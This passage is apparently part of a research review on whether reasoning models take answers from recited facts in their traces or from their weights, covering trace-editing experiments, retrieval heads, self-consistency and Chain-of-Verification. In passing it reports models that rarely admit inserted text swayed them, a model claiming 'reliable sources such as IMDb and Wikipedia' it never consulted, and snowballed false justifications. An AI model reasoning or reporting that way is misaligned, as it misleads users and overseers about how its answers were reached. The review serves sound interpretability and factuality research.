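Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, manipulated both the text and the weights, using multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They changed the text by adding a misleading sentence to the trace, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'". They changed the weights by fine-tuning the model to give a particular wrong answer to the same question. When they did both, they could make the text and the weights favor different wrong answers.

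Both manipulations changed answers in every model tested. One was R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the traces of its larger R1 model. When the two manipulations conflicted, this model followed the sentence in the trace 37.8% of the time and the trained answer 38.1% of the time. Larger models, and models trained with reinforcement learning rather than by imitation, changed their answers less often under either manipulation. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also reports that inserted text changes answers, although the models rarely acknowledge it.

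The balance between the two routes depends on how strong each intervention was, so the near tie in R1-Llama-8B doesn't show that ordinary answers draw on both equally. Eight rounds of training on one wrong answer may create a much stronger association than most facts have. The inserted sentence appealed to an authority rather than stating a false fact, so a model that ignores the supposed expert may still have read its answer from the rest of the trace.

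Training a wrong answer into the weights doesn't isolate the direct route either. When the retrained models wrote a new trace, it sometimes contained arguments for the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this a post-hoc explanation, meaning that the model had in effect determined the answer before it wrote the reasons. But the model could also have recalled the wrong answer from its weights while writing the trace, then copied it from the trace into the final answer.

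To find which parts of R1-Llama-8B determined the outcome, they then selected the 5% of attention heads whose activity best predicted whether the manipulation would succeed. Replacing these heads' activity in the retrained model with activity from the original model restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Putting the retrained model's activity into the original model produced the trained answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. These heads therefore control whether the trained answer appears. But the experiment used no misleading sentence, so it is weaker evidence that the same heads determine in general whether an answer comes from the text or the weights.

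### Models that can keep writing

Li and colleagues made their models answer directly after the edited trace. The results are very different when a model can continue its reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the traces of nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them had solved. One of the seven kinds of edit inserted an invented mathematical fact. The models then continued each edited trace eight times from that point.

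In most conditions, the models recovered from nearly all the edits, meaning that more than half of the eight attempts reached the correct answer. They often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" before correcting themselves, and some edits made the traces more than three times as long. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early edits did more damage than late ones.

A false statement about multiplication is easier to recover from than a false birthplace. The model can check the multiplication by working it out in the text, but without documents it can check the birthplace only against other facts in its weights. The edit that added the false statement also left the question and most of the earlier reasoning in place. The results therefore don't show that models would recover as well from a false fact in a recitation.

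How models return to the subject may also affect whether they recover. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to check its outdated reasoning trace against the documents and follow the documents where they disagreed. It still followed the trace in 73.6% of conflicts, compared with 72.2% without the instruction. When it was given the old trace as notes that might be wrong and wrote new reasoning, it followed the documents in 86.6% of conflicts.

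An inserted sentence may be out of place because the model would never have written it. Researchers can avoid this by resampling, in which the model rewrites the trace from a chosen sentence onward. They then compare the answers that follow the original sentence with the answers that follow rewrites beginning with something different. According to *Thought Anchors* (2025), sentences that recall facts influenced R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers less than sentences that plan or express uncertainty.

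This apparent evidence that recalled facts matter little may be misleading, because *Thought Branches* (2025) finds that when researchers remove a sentence, its content often reappears later in the trace. A removed fact may therefore seem unimportant because the model recalls it again a few sentences later and reads it from there. *Thought Branches* proposes measuring a sentence's influence only in traces where its content never returns. The sentence categories in *Thought Anchors* also include active computation, which suggests that its tasks depend on more than recall.

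### Heads that copy from the context

If answers come from the written text, some part of the network has to copy them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that do this. They hid a short sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it. For example, they asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, which the hidden sentence said was eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. The model could not have known such answers already, so it had to take them from the document.

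A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the same as the one the model is writing. With g_h for the tokens that head h copies and k for the tokens of the hidden sentence, its score is

retrieval score = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9, but only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1. When Wu and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads, the models could no longer find the sentence and generated fluent but wrong answers. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm.

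Another experiment tested Mistral-7B on school and university exam questions, multi-step questions and mathematics problems. Switching off the copying heads made little difference when the model answered directly, but lowered its performance considerably when it reasoned in writing first. This fits the idea that direct answers come mainly from the weights, while answers after written reasoning depend on copying from the context.

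But the context also includes the question. Wu and colleagues found that without these heads, the model often overlooked important information in its input. It may therefore have misread the question and written poor reasoning, rather than written good reasoning and misread it when answering. Switching the heads off only after the model had finished its recitation would distinguish these cases. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a successor that tries to improve these heads, still identifies them using sentences hidden in supplied documents, so it doesn't show how much they copy from text the model wrote itself.

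Another approach blocks attention between parts of the context. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish a path from the prompt through the trace to the answer from a shortcut that bypasses the trace. To measure how much the answer needs the trace, they prevent the answer tokens from attending to it and compute, in the notation used here,

D_KL( p(a | q, r) ‖ p(a | q) )

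This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when blocking the trace leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged, and grows as blocking changes them more. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions with misleading hints. They expected the model that more often acknowledged the hint in its trace to depend on the trace more, but the divergence was higher for the other model. A measure of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the trace tokens did give the expected order. This comparison can't show which measure is right, because acknowledging a hint is not the same as depending on the written text.

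Blocking the question instead of the trace doesn't remove all information about the prompt. As *CASE* (2026) points out, the vectors at the trace's positions already contain some, which the model can still use when it answers. On closed-book questions, the model can also draw on its weights, which no block on attention removes. If the trace names *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the model can recall Kipling from the title without seeing either the question or a sentence that names him.

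### Generated against retrieved passages

Some systems give a model both a passage it wrote and one found by search. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024) tested which passage models follow when the two conflict. The model wrote a passage about each question, and a search model supplied one of similar length from Wikipedia. The researchers kept only the questions for which exactly one of the passages led the model to the correct answer, and gave it both in random order. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in percent.

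| Model | Generated passage is right | Retrieved passage is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34 | 17.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.85 | 14.94 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 90.22 | 18.64 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 70.77 | 21.51 |

If the models had recognised the right passage, both columns would be high. Instead, they mostly followed the generated passage whether it was right or wrong. To express this preference as one number, Tan and colleagues used

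DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

where ρ_gen and ρ_ret are the shares of answers that match those from the generated and the retrieved passage alone. It is 1 if the model always follows the generated passage and −1 if it always follows the retrieved one.

A model's preference for its own passage over a retrieved one does not seem to depend on the passage agreeing with what its weights would have produced anyway. Tan and colleagues tested questions for which the closed-book answer differed from the answers based on either passage, and the preference remained about as strong. With both passages present, GPT-3.5 gave the answer from its own passage 67.83% of the time on Natural Questions, the answer from the retrieved passage 12.91%, and its closed-book answer 0.88%. Across all the combinations of models in this test, the closed-book share was at most 2.61%.

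The selection of questions produced much of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that models read their answers from the text. The set included only questions on which the model had already given up its closed-book answer when it saw either passage alone, which excluded those on which it kept that answer despite a passage. The result does show that a model can write one answer into a passage, give a different one when asked directly, and then follow the passage.

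Tan and colleagues found two better explanations. Generated passages were worded more like the question than retrieved ones were, and the preference was generally stronger where this difference was larger. Retrieved passages also often began or ended in the middle of a topic because the software had cut Wikipedia into chunks of about 100 words. When the researchers cut longer generated passages in the same way, DiffGR on Natural Questions fell from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5, so completeness explained only part of the preference.

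Which model wrote the passage mattered less. Llama 2 13B had a DiffGR of 0.60 with its own passages and 0.42 with those of GPT-3.5, so it preferred generated passages even when another model wrote them. The difference between the scores may come partly from style or quality rather than from the model recognizing its own writing.

These models are from 2023 and answered without a reasoning trace. Newer experiments by Li and colleagues show that models don't always favor their own text over supplied documents. When the trace was given in a separate call, with the documents after it, all three models followed the documents in most HotpotQA conflicts. When the trace came last instead, this share fell by 36 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31 for Qwen3-14B, but only 7 for GPT-OSS-20B. Telling the models that the trace was their own earlier reasoning did not make them rely on it more. A recitation in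 an ordinary reasoning trace is complete, worded much like the question, and placed closer to the answer than anything the user supplied, so it has every advantage that these experiments identified.

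## Can a recited passage confirm the answer that follows it?

Suppose a model writes a passage that gives 1972 as the year a certain bridge opened, and then answers "1972". The passage and the answer come from the same weights, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a match between the notes of two reporters who both attended the opening, and sometimes it is close to no evidence.

### The circular argument

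The case against treating a recitation as confirmation has three premises:

1. The weights produce the passage in response to the question.
2. The same weights produce the answer, with the passage in the context.
3. Agreement between two sources supports a claim only to the extent that they would be unlikely to agree on a falsehood.

If the weights associate the bridge with 1972, the model would probably have given that date without the passage. It may also copy the date from the passage. Hiding the passage from the model prevents copying but doesn't change the weights.

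Bayes' rule shows how much the agreement is worth:

odds(true | agreement) = odds(true) × P(agreement | true) / P(agreement | false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 70% of questions of a certain kind correctly, and that its recited passage contains the same answer in 95% of cases when the answer is right and 90% when it is wrong. Agreement between the passage and the answer then raises the probability that the answer is right from 70% to 71%. Agreement from an encyclopedia that matched 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones would raise it to 98%.

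The passage still shows an outside reader what the model stores, which is some evidence of the truth if the model is usually right about such things. In the example, this evidence is the 70%, and the answer alone would have provided nearly all of it. A passage may also contain other claims that the reader can look up, such as the engineer's name.

### Twenty samples of a false date

The same problem affects a vote over many recitations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bridge opened in 1973, but the model writes 1972 in 95% of its recitations and always answers with the date it recited. About 19 of 20 samples will then give the same wrong date.

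Nineteen of the 20 samples repeat the same error, so their agreement is not independent evidence for 1972. An auditor might still treat the samples as independent, each with a 70% chance of being right. If 1972 and 1973 were the only candidates and equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of 1972 would then be (0.7/0.3)^18, or about four million to one. The exponent is 18 because the one sample that disagrees cancels one of the 19.

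The samples show that this model answers 1972 about 95% of the time. A thousand samples would give a more precise estimate of that share but no more evidence about the bridge. To judge how far to trust such a consistent answer, the auditor needs to check the model's answers to other questions against an outside source and see how often the consistent ones are right.

### What agreement among samples can reveal

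If the model had no date stored and was guessing, its 20 answers would probably name many different years. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a test on this difference in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They call wrong answers "confabulations" if they change with the random choice of tokens. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar, incorrect one.

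Their method samples several answers, usually ten, and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes the entropy over the groups,

H = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of group c. A 19-to-1 split between two dates gives an entropy of 0.2, and 20 different years give 3.0. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) also reports that the more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely it was to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the two percentages were roughly equal.

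Agreement among samples is therefore evidence, but mainly that the model has stored the answer rather than guessed it. Samples of a firmly stored false date have the same low entropy as samples of a firmly stored true one. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, and their claims do not cover errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors separately, counting an error as self-consistent if a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, voting among sampled answers may therefore fail to correct a growing share of their remaining errors.

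Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on the same scale at detecting inconsistent errors, but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. A more informative result is that probes on the models' internal vectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, though still clearly better than guessing.

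### An audit of recited facts

The other way to judge a recitation is to check whether it is true. Gekhman and colleagues did this for 100 Gemini-2.5-Flash reasoning traces per question, using the lists of facts they had extracted for their priming experiments. They gave each fact separately to the same model, with web search, and asked whether it was correct. They discarded traces that had no facts or had facts that the model couldn't confirm or refute. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

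| Final answers that were correct | Clean traces | Hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Correct answers are clearly more common after true recitations, but even a passage that has passed an outside check is a poor guarantee of the answer that follows it. On SimpleQA-Verified, most traces without hallucinations still ended in a wrong answer, and about a quarter of those with hallucinations ended in a right one.

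The checker may also have mislabeled some traces, because it was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it. A true but obscure fact could therefore make a trace count as hallucinated. Obscure subjects also tend to have obscure answers, so this mislabeling could widen the gap. The researchers checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and found all 20 accurate. This is reassuring, but if only three-quarters of the labels of one kind were right, a sample of ten would still be all correct about 6% of the time.

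Some of the gap could result from how a hallucinated trace is defined. If the list of facts states the model's answer, a wrong answer makes the trace count as hallucinated. Gekhman and colleagues filtered out such statements for the priming experiments, but it is unclear from their account of the audit whether they checked the lists before or after filtering.

### Comparing traces for the same question

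Difficult questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind and excluded those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted the share of correct answers after hallucinated traces against the share after clean ones and fitted a line.

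If false facts made no difference, the slope should be about 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the SimpleQA-Verified line passes through zero, a question answered correctly 50% of the time after clean traces would be answered correctly about 42% of the time after hallucinated ones. This gap is much smaller than the gap in the overall figures.

Random error alone can also push the slope below 1. If a model's true success rate after clean traces is 50%, the observed rate in ten traces typically differs from it by about 16 percentage points. Such errors in the horizontal variable flatten a fitted line even when the true success rates are the same for both kinds of trace. The average difference between the two kinds within each question would be easier to interpret, but the researchers don't report it.

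Even if the difference is real, the false fact may not have caused the wrong answer. Suppose the question asks which label represents a musician, and in some traces the model confuses her with another musician of the same name. The model then gets both her birthplace and her label wrong, and correcting the birthplace might not change its answer. The model may also settle on a wrong label first and then write false details that fit it. Comparing traces for the same question controls for differences between questions, but not for these differences between attempts.

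Experiments that insert a false answer into a trace show that written text can change a model's answer. To measure the effect of false supporting facts, researchers would have to replace one with a true fact, leave the rest of the trace unchanged, and have the model answer again.

### Choosing traces by their facts

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much more accurate a system would be if it kept only traces with desirable facts. They calculated the chance of drawing a correct answer from different subsets of the traces they already had, without building such a system. The table gives the expected accuracy in percent.

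| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that recall facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those that recall only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Keeping only the traces that recalled some facts produced about two thirds of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and about half on EntityQuestions. A system could do this without checking whether the facts were true. Requiring them to be correct added only 1.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. These small gains suggest that much of the large gap in the audit came from differences between questions.

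This last gain also depends on the web, since the checker looked up every fact and the model did not confirm its own recitations. A system that can search for all the facts in 100 traces could search for the answer instead. The result is therefore more useful for training, where developers could reward a model for reciting true facts and then deploy it without search.

### Errors that grow out of earlier errors

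Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that a model may write false supporting claims after committing to a wrong answer. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave reasons. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 said no.

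A snowballed hallucination is a false statement that a model makes to fit an earlier error but rejects when asked about it separately. On average over three sets of questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So a false supporting claim doesn't always mean that the model's weights lack the right information.

Only one of the three sets tested recalled facts. Its questions were whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, and the correct answer was always no. GPT-4 wrongly answered yes to 435 of the 500 questions, but rejected its own supporting claim 74% of the time when asked about it separately. In one case, it answered that John P. Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, then wrote in a new session that he had attended Bowdoin College.

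The remaining 26% show the limit of this check. GPT-4 falsely claimed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. In a new session, it repeated the claim and added that he graduated in 1917. The model couldn't see its earlier answer, so it hadn't copied the error. The most natural explanation is that its weights produced the same falsehood twice.

The rejection rates are also weak evidence of how well the models would have recognised true claims. A model that tended to deny whatever it was asked would score well on false claims while wrongly rejecting many true ones, and the researchers report no corresponding rate for true claims.

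When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", both models answered every senator question correctly. Writing the reasons first prevented the early commitment that had led to the false claims, but the reasons themselves could still contain errors. On the other two sets, GPT-4 made only 58 errors in 1,000 questions with this prompt, but 55 of those wrong answers contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

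### Errors in the model's own text

A model may be less likely to correct an error in its own response than in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in both positions and compared how often 14 open models still reached the right answer. The measure was

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in own text) / P(correct | error in user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5%, so the models corrected an error in their own text only about a third as often as the same error in a user's message. These models had not been trained as reasoning models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which suggests that the models were often able to correct the error but didn't.

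Most of these tests inserted errors into arithmetic and other problems that a model can work out again. Tsui also looked at mistakes that models had made themselves in mathematics and factual answers. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. This is far below GPT-4's 87% on snowballed claims, probably because models often have the knowledge to refute those claims. With an ordinary factual error, the model may have no better answer stored, in which case moving the error into a user's message doesn't help.

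### How reasoning can hide an error

Reciting may also make the remaining errors harder to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) asked models what Walter Matthau's first film was. With a step-by-step prompt, one model supported its wrong answer with the phrase "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although it had consulted neither. Its stated certainty was 0.2 without the prompt and 1.0 with it.

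The researchers tested eight ways of detecting wrong answers on four open models, using several datasets and prompts. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the detection score in 440 of 768 settings (57%), only somewhat more than the half one might see if reasoning made no systematic difference. A drop can also have a harmless cause, because reasoning corrects some of the easier errors and leaves those that were already harder to detect.

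The clearest change was in the models' confidence. On a set of science questions, reasoning raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67% to 88% and cut the entropy of its probabilities over the answer options by 93%. After reasoning, the model was usually just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

The formula for recitation explains why this can happen. A model starts with its probability spread over the possible answers. Once it has written a passage that names one of them, the probability of that answer is p(a | q, r), which can be close to 1 even if the model could easily have written a different passage. The uncertainty is now in p(r | q), and it can be detected by sampling several traces but not from a single one. Cheng and colleagues found that methods based on comparing samples held up better than asking the model to evaluate itself. In the Matthau example,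 the right film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of the 15 samples used by one such method.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned separate checking into a procedure in which one model does all the work:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
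3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer, taking the results into account.

In one example, ChatGPT's draft listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, the model answered Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, and the final list left out both politicians.

The variants differ in what is in the model's context during the third step. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt, with the draft still in context. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions together without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so one answer can't influence another. The last version, factor+revise, adds a prompt for each claim, in which the model compares the draft with the new answer and marks any inconsistency.

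The table gives the results for Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and F1 combines precision with completeness. The biography score estimates the percentage of claims supported by retrieved text, as judged by another model.

| Method | People by birthplace, precision | Wikipedia categories, precision | Questions with several answers, F1 | Biographies |
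|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not reported | not reported |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not reported | not reported | not reported | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, which supports the researchers' view that a model tends to repeat errors in its context. But the joint version, which leaves the draft visible, also clearly improved on the draft, so a check can still help when the model is able to copy from it. On biographies, explicitly comparing the draft with the checking answers added 7.7 points, more than twice the gain from hiding the draft. The differences between the two-step and factored versions on lists mean little, because each test had fewer than 60 questions.

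The procedure works mainly by deleting claims. With factor+revise, the average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly 9.3 correct facts before and 8.8 after, while incorrect facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version removed about three quarters of the wrong names but also a third of the right ones.

A model can find errors in its own answers without any new information. On the birthplace lists, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The checking question is probably easier because it follows the usual order of biographies, which name the person before the birthplace, while the list question reverses that order. If the model has stored the wrong birthplace, the same check will confirm the error.

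The wording of the checking question matters too. On the category lists, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 in the factored version, compared with 0.19 for yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question has to include the claim, and in examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim whether or not it was true. An open question such as "Where was she born?" gives the model less to copy.

Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's knowledge limits the possible improvement. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises the same objection for fields such as engineering, where a model without outside data may confirm an outdated or incorrect answer.

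### Asking another model

Agreement from a second model should be stronger evidence, because that model has different weights. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that produced self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-14B. They also detected such errors better when they added a probe on a second model's internal vectors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. The 60% doesn't contradict the 9.6%, because the 9.6% also counts questions that the second model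 answered correctly and comes from a test where models could write any answer.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often picked a wrong one because models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. Models trained on much of the same text can learn the same mistakes.

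### Which checks bring in new evidence

A check helps confirm an answer if the model can't just copy its earlier error and if the check draws on something other than the weights that produced that error.

| Check | Can the model copy the error? | Where does the evidence come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the passage in the same context | Yes | The same weights |
| Ask a yes-or-no question in a new session | Partly, because the question contains the claim | The same weights |
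| Ask an open question in a new session | No, unless the question gives the claim away | The same weights |
| Sample more recitations | No, if each starts afresh | The same weights |
| Ask another model without showing it the passage | No | Other weights, often with similar training text |
| Consult a source or do a calculation outside the model | Only if the model sees the error and misreads the result | Outside the model |

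The first four checks can still correct errors, as the results for Chain-of-Verification show. They help when the weights contain the right fact but the first attempt failed to recall it. Only a source outside the weights can expose a falsehood the model stored firmly. This matters most for obscure facts. Perplexity AI's search-based system scored 61.6 on biographies overall, compared with 71.4 for Llama with factor+revise, but it did better on the rarest facts.

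A model that checks facts with web search still relies on its weights to interpret the results. In the audit by Gekhman and colleagues, the same model that had written the traces also read the search results and judged the facts, so what it had learned in training could still influence how it interpreted an ambiguous page. The web can also repeat a mistake that the model learned in training, so a reliable check needs a source that did not take the claim from the same place as the training data.

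A verified passage supports the answer most strongly when the answer follows from it. If a reader has confirmed a passage that lists the kings of Nepal in order, they can check the model's answer for the tenth king by counting. But a passage can correctly give a musician's birthplace and album titles, and the model can still name the wrong record label.

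## Is such an answer retrieved, memorised or inferred?

When a model writes out the kings of Nepal and then names the tenth, people may call the answer retrieved, memorised or inferred, and all three descriptions may be right. Retrieval, in its strict sense, relates an answer to the text in the model's context. Memorisation relates the model's output to its training data, and inference relates an answer to the statements that support it. A researcher can test for each relation by changing a different thing and checking whether the answer changes with it, so one answer can pass several tests.

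### Three definitions and their tests

An answer is retrieved if the model read it from a text in its context. A researcher can test this by replacing the answer in the text with a false one and checking whether the model then gives the false one. A model can also retrieve an answer from its own recitation, since it doesn't matter who wrote the text. In a looser sense, a model retrieves a fact when it recalls it from its weights, and the test is whether it can produce the fact with no document supplied. This looser sense excludes very little, because nearly every correct answer to a closed-book question passes the test, including those the model worked out from other facts.

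A text is memorised if the model can reproduce it because of particular texts in its training data. Strictly, testing this takes two models, one trained on all the data D and the other on the same data without the texts d. With c for the prompt and x for the output, the researcher computes

log p_D(x | c) − log p_{D∖d}(x | c)

where the subscript gives the data behind each model. If the difference is large, the model can write x because of d. The set d has to include every copy. Thousands of pages print the first digits of pi, and a model trained without one of those pages would recite the digits just as well. Retraining a large model for every question is far too expensive, so researchers rely on estimates and substitutes.

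An answer is inferred if it depends on premises that support it but don't state it. To test this, a researcher changes a premise so that it supports a different answer, and checks whether the model switches to that answer. Weaker dependence isn't enough to show inference. For example, if a model fails when dots replace a paragraph, the paragraph may have helped only by making the question clearer. The premises may also be in the weights rather than in the context. To change one of those, a researcher has to retrain or edit the model, as Shi did to give real people a new country of citizenship.

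### Six cases

The table applies these definitions to six cases, with separate labels for writing the text and giving the answer. "Fetched from the weights" means retrieval in the looser sense.

| Case | Writing the text | Giving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A verbatim passage that contains the answer | Memorised | Retrieved from the passage |
| The digits of pi, then the tenth decimal | Memorised | Retrieved from the string, at a place inferred by counting |
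| "Birds have two wings", then the number of wings a penguin has | Memorised or inferred, if the model writes it | Inferred, if the model uses both premises |
| Nine kings of Nepal, then the tenth | Probably memorised | Fetched from the weights, with the list as a cue |
| A filler trace, then a fact | No label, because researchers supply the filler | Fetched from the weights, or inferred without written steps |
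| A false passage, then a true answer | Memorised only if training texts contained the error | Depends on which part of the passage is false |

Suppose a model recites an encyclopedia sentence about the Queen opening London Bridge in March 1973, and then answers "1973". If changing the year in the sentence changes the answer, the model retrieved the answer from the sentence. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the model's weights. The model has memorised the sentence in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone where the answer came from.

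With pi, changing the last digit of the string to 7 can show that the model takes its answer from the string, but not that it counts, since it might just copy the last digit. Inserting an extra digit near the start instead would distinguish counting from copying. The string would still end in 5, but that 5 would be the eleventh decimal and the tenth would be 3. A model that counts would answer 3, while one that copies the last digit or recalls the answer from its weights would still answer 5.

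Liu and colleagues wrote the premises about penguins as a demonstration, and they should lead the model to infer the answer. However, a model could copy "two" from the premise about birds because it is next to "wings", without using the premise that a penguin is a bird. Changing "two" to "four" wouldn't distinguish inference from copying, because the answer would become "four" either way. A better test would state that birds have two wings and insects have four, and then change only whether a penguin is described as a bird or an insect.

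Liu and colleagues also assigned a type of reasoning, such as deduction, induction or analogy, to some of the statements that had corrected an answer. These types describe how a person would get from the statement to the answer. In their example of induction, the model has to complete "an easel can have [blank] or four legs", and the generated statement is "A tripod is a kind of easel." Adding the statement raised the probability of "three" only from 0.45 to 0.46, so the model made very little use of the supposed premise.

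In the Nepal case, the model couldn't copy the answer from the list of the other nine kings. It may have continued a memorised sequence, or the names may have acted more like a premise by clarifying the question, although nine names don't imply a tenth. To test for inference, a researcher could delete the first king and renumber the others, so that the list ended at number eight. A model that reasons from the numbers would then treat Birendra as the ninth king and name his successor, while one that only uses the names as a cue would still answer "Birendra".

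A filler trace contains neither the answer nor any premises. When Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the right year for Mary Engle Pennington after repeated copies of "Let me think.", the year came from its weights or a lucky guess. The model may still have inferred the year, since inference doesn't require written steps. Brauer and colleagues found that models can recall two numbers and add them while processing dots.

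*State over Tokens* (2025) makes a related argument about ordinary reasoning traces. It distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. On this view, the tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and their English meaning is a poor guide to that computation. This describes ordinary traces better than it describes filler, whose fixed tokens can't carry a result forward.

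The audit by Gekhman and colleagues showed that true answers quite often follow false passages. If a passage gives the wrong birthplace for an engineer but the right employer, the model can retrieve the employer from it. If the passage gives the wrong employer and the model still names the right one, the answer probably came from the weights. A model can even infer a true answer from false premises, such as concluding that penguins have two wings because penguins are insects and insects have two wings. None of the three labels implies that the answer, or the text behind it, is true.

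### How researchers use the words

Sun and colleagues describe recitation both as retrieval from the weights and as a kind of memorisation. Earlier studies had prompted models with the exact opening of a training text and checked whether they continued it word for word. Sun and colleagues say that their method relies instead on "fuzzy memorization", because their prompts differ from the training text but still help the model reproduce what it learned. Recitation can consistently be called both retrieval and memorisation if retrieval is meant in its looser sense. But fuzzy memorisation is difficult to test, because a researcher has to decide how closely a recited passage must match a source before asking whether that source explains it.

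Sun and colleagues also cite a finding that an earlier closed-book model, fine-tuned on pairs of questions and answers, owed its high scores mainly to memorised training questions. A model that has memorised such a pair can answer the question without knowing anything else about the subject. They gave their own models only a few examples in the prompt, partly to limit this effect.

Gekhman and colleagues use the term "generative self-retrieval" for factual priming, which differs from the recitation that Sun and colleagues describe. Sun and colleagues want the recited passage to contain the answer, so that the model can read it there. In priming, the model recalls related facts and usually has to recall the answer from its weights too. Calling this whole process retrieval doesn't explain how recalling one fact makes another easier to recall, which is the part that most needs explaining.

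Calderon and colleagues test encoding with thinking turned off, to separate recall from inference. They consider their profile of inference without encoding less reliable, and note that their encoding tasks may sometimes miss a fact the model has stored. This is probably rare for facts that are easy to recall, since in fewer than 0.5% of cases a model failed the encoding test but still knew the fact without thinking.

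This separates recall from written inference, but not from inference in general. Turning off thinking keeps a model from writing out its inferences, but the model can still make some of them within a forward pass. The rule also counts a fact as recalled if the model has encoded it but can give it only with thinking, even if the model worked it out in the trace.

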